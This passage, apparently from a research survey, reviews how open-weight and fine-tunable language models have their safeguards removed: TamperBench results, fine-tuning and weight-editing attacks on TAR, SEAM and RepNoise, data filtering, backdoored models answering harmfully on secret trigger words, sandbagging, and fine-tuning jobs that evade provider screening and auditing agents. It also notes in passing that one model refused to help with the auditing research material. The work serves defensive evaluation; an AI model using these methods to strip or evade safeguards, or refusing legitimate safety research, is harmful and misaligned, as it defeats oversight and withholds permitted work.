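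The best time for outsiders to test a model is before the developer publishes the weights, when the results could still change the decision to publish. Moonshot planned to release the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro less than two weeks after each model became available as a service. During that time, outsiders could test the models with prompts, as the two government institutes did with K3, but they could not tamper with them unless Moonshot gave them access to the weights. Struppek and colleagues published their results for K3.1 Pro on 9 November, five days after Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

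## TamperBench and the problem of comparing results

The evaluators of Kimi K2.5 reported how many dollars and hours of work their attack took. Che and colleagues counted training steps, and Greenblatt and colleagues counted examples. Nobody can tell from these figures whether K2.5 was easier to tamper with than the unlearned Llama models. The researchers also used different training data and tested the altered models on different questions.

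People who develop safeguards have the same problem. *TamperBench* compares how four papers tested the defences they proposed. Between them, the papers used six measures of harmfulness or usefulness, and no two papers shared any.

### Steps, examples, dollars and hours

Researchers often measure an attacker's effort in training steps, but a step can involve very different amounts of work. The amount of text used is

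tokens = steps × examples per step × tokens per example.

If each example has 500 tokens, 1,000 training steps use 4 million tokens with 8 examples per step and 32 million with 64. The same step also takes roughly nine times as much computation on a model with 70 billion weights as on one with 8 billion.

Mixing units can make two findings seem to disagree more than they do. Casper and colleagues write that papers on defences often report resistance to harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of *examples*, while outside teams find resistance to several hundred *steps* at best. *TamperBench* repeats this comparison but gives both figures in steps. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples are about 310 steps, so the two findings could agree.

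Some of the gap is real, though. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) reports that TAR's developers claimed it resisted up to 5,000 steps. The abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2025), which published the method, claimed only hundreds of steps.

Even a large number of training steps may be a small obstacle. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the training data could be harder, but it's unclear how much this would hold an attacker back. Labour is the hardest of these to compare, because a published figure may cover only the successful run and omit weeks of failed attempts.

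### How a small change can reverse a verdict

Qi and colleagues retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, on models that the defences' developers had released. They mostly used attacks that the developers claimed the defences could withstand.

For RepNoise, they used the original code, data and settings and changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled for each run. In two of the settings, the most successful of five runs made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed and that the third raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. In the new tests, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the original Llama's score.

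The developers' figures fell within the range of the new results, so the developers had reported a genuine outcome, but an attacker could get a better one by trying again. If an attack works 30% of the time, a single test will make the defence look sound 70% of the time. But an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵).

Replacing the developers' training code with a widely used library also made the attacks more reliable. A small change to the training schedule, which Qi and colleagues chose after studying how TAR worked, had the same effect.

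Even the format of the questions mattered. An early TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues presented the questions as a chat and had a person or another model find the answer in the full reply, it scored above 45%. Nobody had tampered with the model further, so the standard test had failed to detect knowledge it still had. TAR's developers released a new version without this weakness, but it often replied with nonsense to harmless biology questions.

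Averaging results can also hide a failure. TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of the same fine-tuning approach on the same data. Only two used LoRA, and both broke the defence. An attacker would therefore use LoRA, but the main results gave the average of all 28. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% accuracy and two raised it to 65% (invented figures), the average would be under 28%, close to random guessing.

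These problems continued after TAR. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) argues that researchers had still not systematically tested such defences against simpler, well-known attacks.

### What TamperBench tests

A team including researchers from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI released *TamperBench* in February 2026 and revised it for a data-mining conference that August. They ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to about eight billion weights. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

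Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model, and the ninth perturbs its activations. Two of the fine-tuning attacks use harmless text, to imitate accidental damage to the safeguards. Two use harmful examples, and another uses harmful examples translated into French. The other three use jailbreak-tuning, in which the harmful examples share a framing and the model learns to comply with requests that use it.

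For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 sets of training settings, using earlier results to choose later ones. That comes to 6,720 runs (21 × 8 × 40). The researchers did not search over settings for the activation attack, because each run took about seven or eight times as much computation.

They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT and usefulness with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten choices per question. An attack had to preserve at least 90% of the model's original MMLU-Pro score to count. If *H*(*s*) and *U*(*s*) are the harmfulness and usefulness after an attack with settings *s*, and *U*₀ is the usefulness before it, the reported result is

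max of *H*(*s*) over all tested *s* with *U*(*s*) ≥ 0.9 × *U*₀.

### Why the search and the limit matter

The invented example below shows how the choice of settings can change which of two models looks safer. "Harm" is the StrongREJECT score after tampering, and "loss" is the share of the original MMLU-Pro score that the attack removed.

| Settings | Model A: harm | Model A: loss | Model B: harm | Model B: loss |
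|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 0.22 | 2% | 0.48 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 3% | 0.61 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 6% | 0.66 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 8% | 0.92 | 55% |

An evaluator who tried only the default settings would conclude that model A was safer. Averaging all four results gives the same ranking, with 0.54 for A and 0.67 for B. But an attacker can choose the settings, and the strongest attack that keeps the model useful reaches 0.86 on A and only 0.66 on B, so B is safer against this attacker. Without the limit on lost usefulness, B's worst score would be 0.92, from an attack that ruined the model, and A would again rank as safer.

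The same thing happened in the real experiment. The researchers picked the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning, regardless of usefulness, and its MMLU-Pro score had dropped from 59% to 18%. StrongREJECT still rated its answers as harmful, but a model that degraded would probably be little help to an attacker.

A damaged model can also look safe because it can no longer give useful answers to anything, and one general test isn't enough to show that a model still works. Qi and colleagues found that the newer TAR model's MMLU score was moderately lower than the original Llama's, at 55.0% compared with 65.7%, but its score on grade-school maths problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%.

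The highest score in a search depends on how many settings the evaluator tried, so the best of 40 isn't comparable with the best of 10. The score may also be partly due to luck. Luck in training is relevant because an attacker can keep a model that happens to turn out well. Evaluators can separate it from luck in grading, which is irrelevant, by testing the highest-scoring model again on new questions.

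The search in *TamperBench* maximised harmfulness, and the researchers discarded the damaged models afterwards. For a model that is easily damaged, the search may have used many of its 40 trials on settings whose results would be discarded, and so missed a stronger attack that did less damage.

### Which attacks were most severe

Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The researchers therefore found no family of models that was clearly safe to modify.

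The most severe attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning that sets a model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. It produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. But ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples was almost as severe, averaging 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA, so a defence that stopped only jailbreak-tuning would achieve little. Fine-tuning on the French examples averaged 0.76, and the activation attack was comparatively mild on the larger models.

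Fine-tuning on harmless text also weakened safeguards. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after these attacks and 0.85 after the malicious ones. A business that adapts a model may therefore make it noticeably less safe, though not nearly as harmful as a deliberate attacker could make it.

### The effect of post-training

The researchers compared base models, which have had only the initial training, with post-trained versions. After tampering, the post-trained models were generally less harmful than the base models in the Qwen3 family, but more harmful in the Llama family. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores after malicious attacks, from a grader that the researchers used to check their main one.

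| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

After tampering, the base and post-trained Llama models with eight billion weights refused equally often. The post-trained model gave slightly more specific and convincing answers, probably because it was better at following instructions, so the results don't show that post-training weakened Llama's safeguards. The post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often than the base models and gave poorer harmful answers, although the refusal rates were almost the same at eight billion weights. The details of Qwen's safety training are not public, so the experiment can't show what caused the difference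 between the two families.

Small models can look resistant for a similar reason. With the main grader, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 after malicious attacks and the eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.84, but they refused at nearly the same rate. The small model scored lower mostly because it was worse at answering.

The choice of grader alone changed some of the conclusions. After malicious attacks, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 with the main grader and 0.76 with the other. A version defended with a method called CRL scored 0.85 and 0.70, so CRL appeared useless with the main grader but modestly helpful with the other.

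### How the defended models did

With the main grader, CRL reduced the damage done by harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but its worst case was 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the answers marked wrong gave the correct choice without the letter the test asked for, but counting those raised TAR's score only to 24%.

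The limit on lost usefulness is relative to each model's own score before the attack, which matters for a model as damaged as TAR. An attack on TAR could count as preserving usefulness if the score stayed above about 16%, but the undefended Llama would have to lose almost two thirds of its score to fall that low. Also comparing every attacked model with the undefended original would show this loss.

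The researchers applied seven defences to each of three models, using the default settings from the original papers. None withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Because default settings may put a defence at a disadvantage, as they do an attack, the researchers also searched for better settings for two of the defences. One of these, Booster, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after a weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength version of the same attack, every defended model still reached at least 0.82, so a paper that tested only the weakened attack could have made the defence look much more effective than it was.

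An earlier version of *TamperBench* described Triplet, another name for CRL, as often the most robust defence and the best at preserving capability. The revised version emphasises that the defences largely failed. Both can be true, because a defence can outperform the others and still be weak. Two of the *TamperBench* researchers had helped develop CRL, and another had helped develop jailbreak-tuning. Tests by an unconnected team would therefore be useful, although these connections don't show bias and the revision made CRL look less impressive.

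### What the benchmark leaves out

The main results cover only small models. In a preliminary test with harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, both higher than the eight-billion-weight models in the same families. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model, but the test included only two larger models, both far smaller than the leading open-weight ones.

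The benchmark's attacks also cover only part of what an attacker could do. None involves pruning the model, merging it with another or editing its weights directly. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for ICML 2026, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate prompts or activations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires. Casper and colleagues had already judged that neither an earlier version of *TamperBench* nor *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), another open toolkit for testing models without their safeguards, covered the full range of threats.

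Even the attacks TamperBench includes could be stronger. In a side experiment with LoRA, training on a larger set of harmful examples raised the highest StrongREJECT score from about 0.63 to 0.70. The benchmark's "worst case" is the worst result from 40 trials with a fixed amount of data.

The experiments deal with refusals, so they can't show how well other safeguards work, such as keeping hazardous material out of the training data. StrongREJECT grades single written answers, so it can't measure what an agent might do with a web browser, software tools and several days to pursue a goal. It also doesn't measure real-world harm, and the headline figures don't include the attacker's costs.

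MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for some abilities but not all. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and one coding test also fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases. Changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, were unrelated to changes in MMLU-Pro scores. An evaluator who wants to know whether a tampered model could still help with biology therefore has to test that directly.

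### What an evaluator should publish

Qi and colleagues suggest that claims about safeguards should be as specific as the ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 can resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about a model would state the kinds of tampering it can resist, the attacker's resources and the amount of effort. Qi and colleagues also recommend testing each defence with attacks designed for it, repeating the runs and using more than one measure of safety and usefulness.

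Their recommendations and the problems with comparing results suggest what a report on a tampering test should contain.

| What to publish | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and its scores before the attack | Whether two tests used the same model, and what the attack changed |
| Assumed access, skill and budget | Whether the test fits the threat |
| Every kind of attack tried, including failures | What the evaluator left untested |
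| Number of settings and repeated runs, and the rule for choosing the reported one | How much searching and luck contributed |
| Worst result and the spread, besides any average | Whether an average hides a successful attack |
| Harmfulness and several usefulness scores, with the grader and question format | Whether the model still works and how far the score depends on the test |
| Steps, examples, tokens, computing time, money and working hours, including failed attempts | How the effort compares with other studies |

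An evaluator can publish all of this without releasing the harmful training examples, the attack settings that worked best, the modified model or its hazardous answers. The *TamperBench* researchers released their code and described their search in detail, which seems reasonable for small models that people can already modify with published methods. Releasing the same material for a far more capable model could give attackers real help.

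But withholding the details makes the results harder for others to check. The developers of RepNoise and TAR had released their models and code, which allowed Qi and colleagues to show that the tests of both methods were misleading. If evaluators keep such material private, they should give it to an independent team that can rerun the attack, change the seeds and settings, and publish the new scores even when they contradict the original ones.

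## Safeguards built to resist tampering, and how they fared

Outside researchers broke RepNoise and TAR by fine-tuning, the kind of attack that the developers had built both defences to withstand. In 2026 other researchers attacked TAR and a related defence, SEAM, without training the models. Developers apply TAR and SEAM to a finished model so that its safeguards survive modification. They can also filter hazardous material out of the training data, which leaves less knowledge in the model for an attacker to recover.

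### Making fine-tuning fail

In TAR's rehearsals, each simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues adjust the original weights to reduce

λ₁ × (harmfulness after the attack) + λ₂ × (loss of general ability),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. They had trouble finding a good measure of harmfulness. When they rewarded the model for making large errors on hazardous text, its errors shot up for the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, so a patient attacker would have succeeded. Rewarding the model for staying undecided between possible next words eventually worked for the whole length of the simulated attack.

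In the developers' own tests, the TAR model averaged 35% on WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded 64% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary one.

SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Each step of fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient for harmful examples and *g*ₒ the gradient for ordinary text. A small step of size η on harmful examples changes the error on ordinary text by about

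−η (*g*ₕ · *g*ₒ).

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative and the error on ordinary text goes up. SEAM trains the model until the gradients oppose each other, so an attacker who teaches it to comply with harmful requests also makes it worse at other tasks. In the developers' tests, the defence itself barely lowered the model's performance. The model averaged 50.8% on four general benchmarks, against 51.6% without SEAM, and could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before.

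### Attacks that involve no training

For *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained their own versions of TAR and SEAM on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to protect its refusals. They then edited the weights to remove a component linked to refusing. In a separate attack, called prefilling, they wrote the opening words of the model's answer.

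Before any attack, the SEAM model gave harmful answers to at most 2% of requests in three standard sets. After weight editing, the rate rose to between 73% and 96%, not far below the undefended model's 85% to 97%. TAR resisted editing better, with rates of 26%, 62% and 33%. Prefilling alone added no more than 9 percentage points against either defence, but it could strengthen another attack. On a SEAM model with three billion weights, editing alone produced harmful answers to 41% of requests and prefilling alone to 20%, while the two together produced them for 80%.

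These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success. The researchers made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as a success if any version answered it harmfully. A single edit that had worked well on other requests still got harmful answers from the SEAM model to 58% and 84% of requests in two of the sets. It got only 8% in the third, though five edits were enough to reach 90%. The grader also marked answers only as harmful or not, so the results don't show how useful the answers were.

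The researchers also built their own defence, ART, which trains a model against simulated weight editing, much as TAR trains one against simulated fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to harmful answers in an experiment on one of the three sets.

| Defence | After fine-tuning | After weight editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 99 |
| SEAM | 73 | 98 |
| TAR | 50 | 83 |
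| ART | 77 | 65 |
| TAR and ART together | 43 | 67 |

ART held up best of the defences against weight editing but looked useless against fine-tuning, so an evaluator who tried only one of these attacks would misjudge it. As the steering experiment on Kimi K2.5 had already suggested, resistance to one family of attack is weak evidence of resistance to another, and an evaluator needs to try at least one attack from each family before calling a model tamper-resistant. Combining defences helped, but even the best combination left the model answering more than 40% of the requests after either attack.

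It is unclear how well TAR resists weight editing because the reported figures conflict. The table gives 83%, but the main experiment gave 26% for the same base model and set of requests. On another set, the paper reports 33% in one place and 77% in another for what should be the same search. SEAM's failure is much more consistent, perhaps because its trap is triggered by fine-tuning on harmful examples, which editing the weights directly doesn't involve.

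Neither result refutes what TAR's developers claimed, because they said they were considering only attackers who fine-tune. The retest covered versions of TAR that protect refusals, so it doesn't show whether weight editing would restore knowledge that TAR had suppressed. But people who download a model can attack it however they like, and most would probably try an edit that takes little compute before they try training.

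*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion with different models. The researchers tested a Qwen model with nine billion weights, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM, a small model whose developers had built safety into its initial training. They used malicious instructions with prefilled answers, and separately altered the activations linked to refusal. Harmful answers increased substantially. They recommend that developers test prompts, activations and weights before releasing a model.

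### Leaving the knowledge out

Weight editing works because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, using all the data for some models and a filtered version for others.

The filter first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms typical of papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. The strict version of the filter removed all the rest. A more lenient version did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept about half of them. Even when the researchers used the classifier throughout, filtering took less than 1% as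 much computation as training the model.

The list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. This over-filtering did little measurable damage to the average score on four general benchmarks, which was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strict filter and 57.9% with the lenient one.

Measuring the models' knowledge of hazardous biology was harder, because many WMDP-Bio questions can be answered with shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly this way. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% and 35%. In a harder format, where a model rates each answer without being shown the others,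 the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones scored 24% and 27%, about the same as guessing.

This weakness in the benchmark also affects Che and colleagues' unlearning results. A model whose score rises from 25% to 45% after tampering may have recovered only its ability to spot a likely-looking answer. But for every method except TAR, their best tampering attack raised the score above 55%, so their main finding still holds.

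### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of papers on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking. Che and colleagues had tested circuit breaking under the name representation rerouting. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. A business could therefore adapt a filtered model without accidentally restoring the hazardous knowledge.

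The fine-tuning data included papers that experts had used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, which makes the filtered models' resistance more impressive. However, even the unfiltered model had relatively little of the knowledge being tested. It scored 43% on the 868 harder questions, while Llama 3.1 8B scores 65%. The models also had no chat training, and the researchers tested them only on biology.

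Perturbing the activations worked better than expected as an attack. It raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, though not in the harder format. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack made the models better at taking tests. Another of their experiments suggests the same. They trained filtered models on biology texts that another model had rewritten to be false, hoping to make the models' ignorance more durable, but scores often went up. False texts shouldn't teach correct answers, so the models had probably become better at guessing.

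The University of Oxford (2025) quotes Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, as saying that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training. This overstates the evidence, since the paper itself says that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount of fine-tuning and that other attacks might bring out more of these capabilities.

### Supplying the answer in the prompt

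A model that lacks certain knowledge can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

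How serious this is depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need a model to read it. But a model might help a novice find the paper, combine it with others and work out what to do next. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders, so a model that knows no hazardous biology may also be worse at searching for it. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

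The same weakness could be useful in a closed model, because a company could train the model without the hazardous material and give it access to a reference database only when trusted researchers use the model.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested a small model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text from its training data. Compared with an unfiltered version, it was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning and was more vulnerable to prompts filled with examples of harmful answers. They suggest that a model can't work out precise scientific facts without the few documents that contain them, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply almost anywhere.

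### Why filtering seemed to do little in gpt-oss

According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss study found that that model's filtering was ineffective. They suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter, but developers rarely report in their documents how much data they removed or how they chose it. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, and their strict filter cut 8% to 9% of all documents. A company that wants its model to be good at biology would probably remove less.

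Model size could also matter. The larger gpt-oss has about 17 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and a more capable model may piece together hazardous knowledge from harmless texts. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether more capable models need more extensive filtering.

The two studies also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of terms from the same collection of papers that many of the WMDP-Bio questions were based on, so their filter fitted their test unusually well. OpenAI tested laboratory troubleshooting as well as factual knowledge, and let the fine-tuned gpt-oss search the web. The *Deep Ignorance* models could use hazardous information once they had it, so a filtered model that can browse may do well on a test it would fail from memory. The two results may therefore not conflict.

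The best way to find out would be to train two versions of a large model, one with the filter and one without, and run the same attacks on both, with and without web access. Only a few companies could afford to do this at the scale of gpt-oss.

### Thousands of steps claimed, several hundred confirmed

Developers claim more resistance than the several hundred steps that outside teams have confirmed. Part of the gap comes from confusing the number of examples with the number of steps. Another part arises because developers report too few runs to notice that an attack sometimes succeeds.

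How developers choose their attacks also matters. Tamirisa and colleagues added some attacks to their tests after finding that these broke earlier versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it means they partly fitted the finished version to its own test. An outside team starts with the finished version and looks for whatever the developers missed.

A claim about steps also applies only to the attack that produced it. Let *N*(*a*) be the number of training steps that attack *a* needs to break a defence. A developer who runs one attack for 5,000 steps without success has shown that *N*(*a*) is greater than 5,000 for that attack. But an attacker can pick the easiest one, so what matters is

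min of *N*(*a*) over all attacks *a*.

Each new attack can lower this minimum but never raise it, so confirmed resistance tends to shrink as more people test a defence. Weight editing involves no training steps (*N* is zero), so counting them cannot measure a defence's resistance to it.

The 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* need similar care. O'Brien and colleagues list the largest attacks in earlier studies, including up to 500 steps for TAR's developers and 1,000 for an outside retest of TAR. Their own attack looks 10 to 20 times as long. But they used 16 examples per step, while the earlier teams used up to 128 and 64. That gives 160,000 examples for O'Brien and colleagues and at most 64,000 for each of the earlier teams, so the real difference may be closer to a factor of 2.5. (The comparison with circuit breaking isn't affected, because those models faced the same attack as the filtered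 ones.)

Casper and O'Brien led both *Deep Ignorance* and the later survey of open problems. The survey still gave several hundred steps as the best result confirmed by outsiders, so they evidently did not count their own tests as confirmation. They have released the *Deep Ignorance* models, so other teams can look for attacks they missed.

### Whether a cheap attack makes a defence worthless

The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip. Many attacks on other defences would cost less. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

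The price of computing doesn't include the cost of training data, though. O'Brien and colleagues had a ready-made collection of papers, and they cite an estimate of more than $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and questions. An attacker who wanted genuinely dangerous material might need expert help to assemble it, though nobody has measured how good the data would have to be. Getting the data is also an obstacle only if the model lacks the knowledge, not if a defence merely hides it.

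Even a weak defence can stop careless, impatient or unskilled people and keep businesses from removing safeguards by accident. Tamirisa and colleagues also argue that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a model anyone can easily turn to harmful uses may fall short of that duty.

The strongest reason to doubt these safeguards is that an attack has to succeed only once. People already share models with their safeguards removed, so the cost to the first attacker, whether $100 or $50,000, may not deter later users. A defence can also do harm if a developer uses it to justify releasing a model that would otherwise have been too dangerous.

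TAR also makes the model worse for every honest user. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, it lowered the model's MMLU score from 68% to 47%, which is a poor trade for a safeguard that a determined attacker can remove. Filtering looks like a much better trade, since it added less than 1% to the cost of training and barely changed general scores. A developer could reasonably filter hazardous biology from the training data of every open-weight model, while still assuming, when deciding whether to publish the weights, that someone will eventually put the knowledge back.

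## Outside access to closed models

Outsiders can tamper with an open-weight model on their own, but to tamper with a closed model they need the developer's permission and usually its computers. The developer can offer a fine-tuning service, provide a version of the model without refusals, let evaluators work on its premises, or run their tests in a secure environment that keeps the weights hidden. These arrangements differ in what evaluators can learn and in how much control the developer keeps over the tests.

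### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

The GPT-3.5 experiment that Che and colleagues cite used a fine-tuning service that OpenAI opened to GPT-3.5 Turbo customers in 2023. Customers could send prompts to their fine-tuned copies but never saw the weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues used this service to attack the model's safeguards in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They could choose only the training data and the number of passes through it.

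The test used 330 harmful requests of kinds that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited, and GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of answers were graded 5. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised this to 88.8%, and a hundred examples raised it to 91.8%. Ten examples had less effect on the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, which went from 0.3% to 50%. The training methods differed, however, so this doesn't show that Llama had stronger safeguards.

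The training data didn't have to be harmful. Ten examples that only taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to put obedience first raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%. Training on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%.

### How providers can screen fine-tuning jobs

A provider can check the training data, change the training, or test the finished model. Qi and colleagues tried all three. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests in their training data and 21 of the 100 answers, and the check built into the fine-tuning service blocked none of the 100 examples. GPT-4 flagged all 100 as harmful, but none of the ten other examples that taught obedience.

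Adding 100 examples of safe behaviour to the harmful ones cut the rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23%, still far above the original 1.8%. Tests of the finished model were also easy to fool. The researchers trained a version that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of ordinary requests but to 63.3% of requests containing a few secret words. They told OpenAI about their results before publishing, so the company may have tightened its checks since then.

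Two years later, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, worked as outsiders through OpenAI's fine-tuning service to reproduce eight published attacks on GPT models, and all eight still evaded its defences. The researchers then built an automated auditor from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, avoiding the stronger Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the material. The auditor could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run tests adapted to whatever it found. If the training data taught a cipher, for example, the auditor could learn the cipher and ask harmful questions in it. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

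With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A standard test of harmful requests caught 19.4% at the same rate, probably because many of the attacked models misbehaved only when someone used the right cipher, phrase or instruction. But more tools didn't always help. When no false alarms were allowed, the full set caught only 6.2% of the attacks, while a smaller set caught 45.3%.

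The 1% figure is also uncertain because it represents one false alarm in 100 audits, 20 on each of five harmless models. Even if the figure is accurate, most flags at a large service could be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. The auditor would flag about 100 honest customers and 6 attackers, so about one flag in 19 would be correct. A provider could reasonably use such flags to choose jobs for a person to review, but not to ban customers automatically.

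### What a fine-tuning service can reveal

An evaluator testing how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals submits much the same job as an attacker. If the provider's screening blocks the job, the evaluator learns that the screening worked that time but nothing about how robust the model is. Evaluators therefore need an exemption from the screening, or a separate test with the screening switched off.

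Evaluators also need to know exactly how the provider trained the copy. If a provider added safety examples to every fine-tuning job without disclosing it, an evaluator could measure a harmfulness rate of 23% on a model that would reach 91.8% without those examples. The lower figure would be a fair estimate of what a customer could achieve through the service, but it would badly understate what someone could do with stolen weights.

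An ordinary fine-tuning service, which accepts training examples and lets the user query the resulting model, also excludes most kinds of tampering. Che and colleagues found four attacks whose success correlated with that of prompt attacks, and only one of them, benign fine-tuning, is possible through such a service. The service is still useful for testing whether a model is sandbagging, since in the experiments with password-locked models, training on a single correct answer was often enough to expose a hidden skill.

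### A version without refusals

Developers can also do the tampering themselves and give evaluators the tampered model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that companies have versions of their models without safety training, even if they never sell them. Evaluators can use such a "helpful-only" version to measure the most a model can do on dangerous tasks, and compare it with the public version to measure how well the safeguards work.

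A commercial product usually combines a model with filters on its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues note that auditors who have only prompts can't study the filters separately from the model. An auditor who gets a refusal doesn't know whether the model declined or a filter blocked the request or the answer. Switching off the filters removes this ambiguity but leaves the model's own refusals in place, so evaluators should say whether they tested without the filters, without the refusals, or without both.

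A helpful-only version doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to remove the refusals, and it might still be sandbagging. It may also be less capable than the product if the developer made it from an earlier copy or damaged it while removing refusals, as the blue team did in the auditing game. Evaluators should therefore compare the general ability of the two versions before using the helpful-only one to estimate the product's full capability.

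Developers have reason to limit access, because a leaked password would give an outsider a model that complies with almost any request. Developers also control which version the evaluators get. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a company could submit one version for testing and sell another. They suggest giving each version an identifier that doesn't reveal how the model works. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, propose checking a digital fingerprint of the model before a test. But a matching fingerprint can't show that a helpful-only version is as capable as the model customers use, because the two have different weights.

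### The argument for access to the internals

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to examine and modify a model's internals even if customers will only ever send it prompts. One reason is that access to the weights makes testing more efficient, because auditors can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt are most likely to make the model fail. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that people had optimised on open-weight models and then tried on the closed ones. Auditors with access to the closed models' weights could have optimised the prompts on those models directly.

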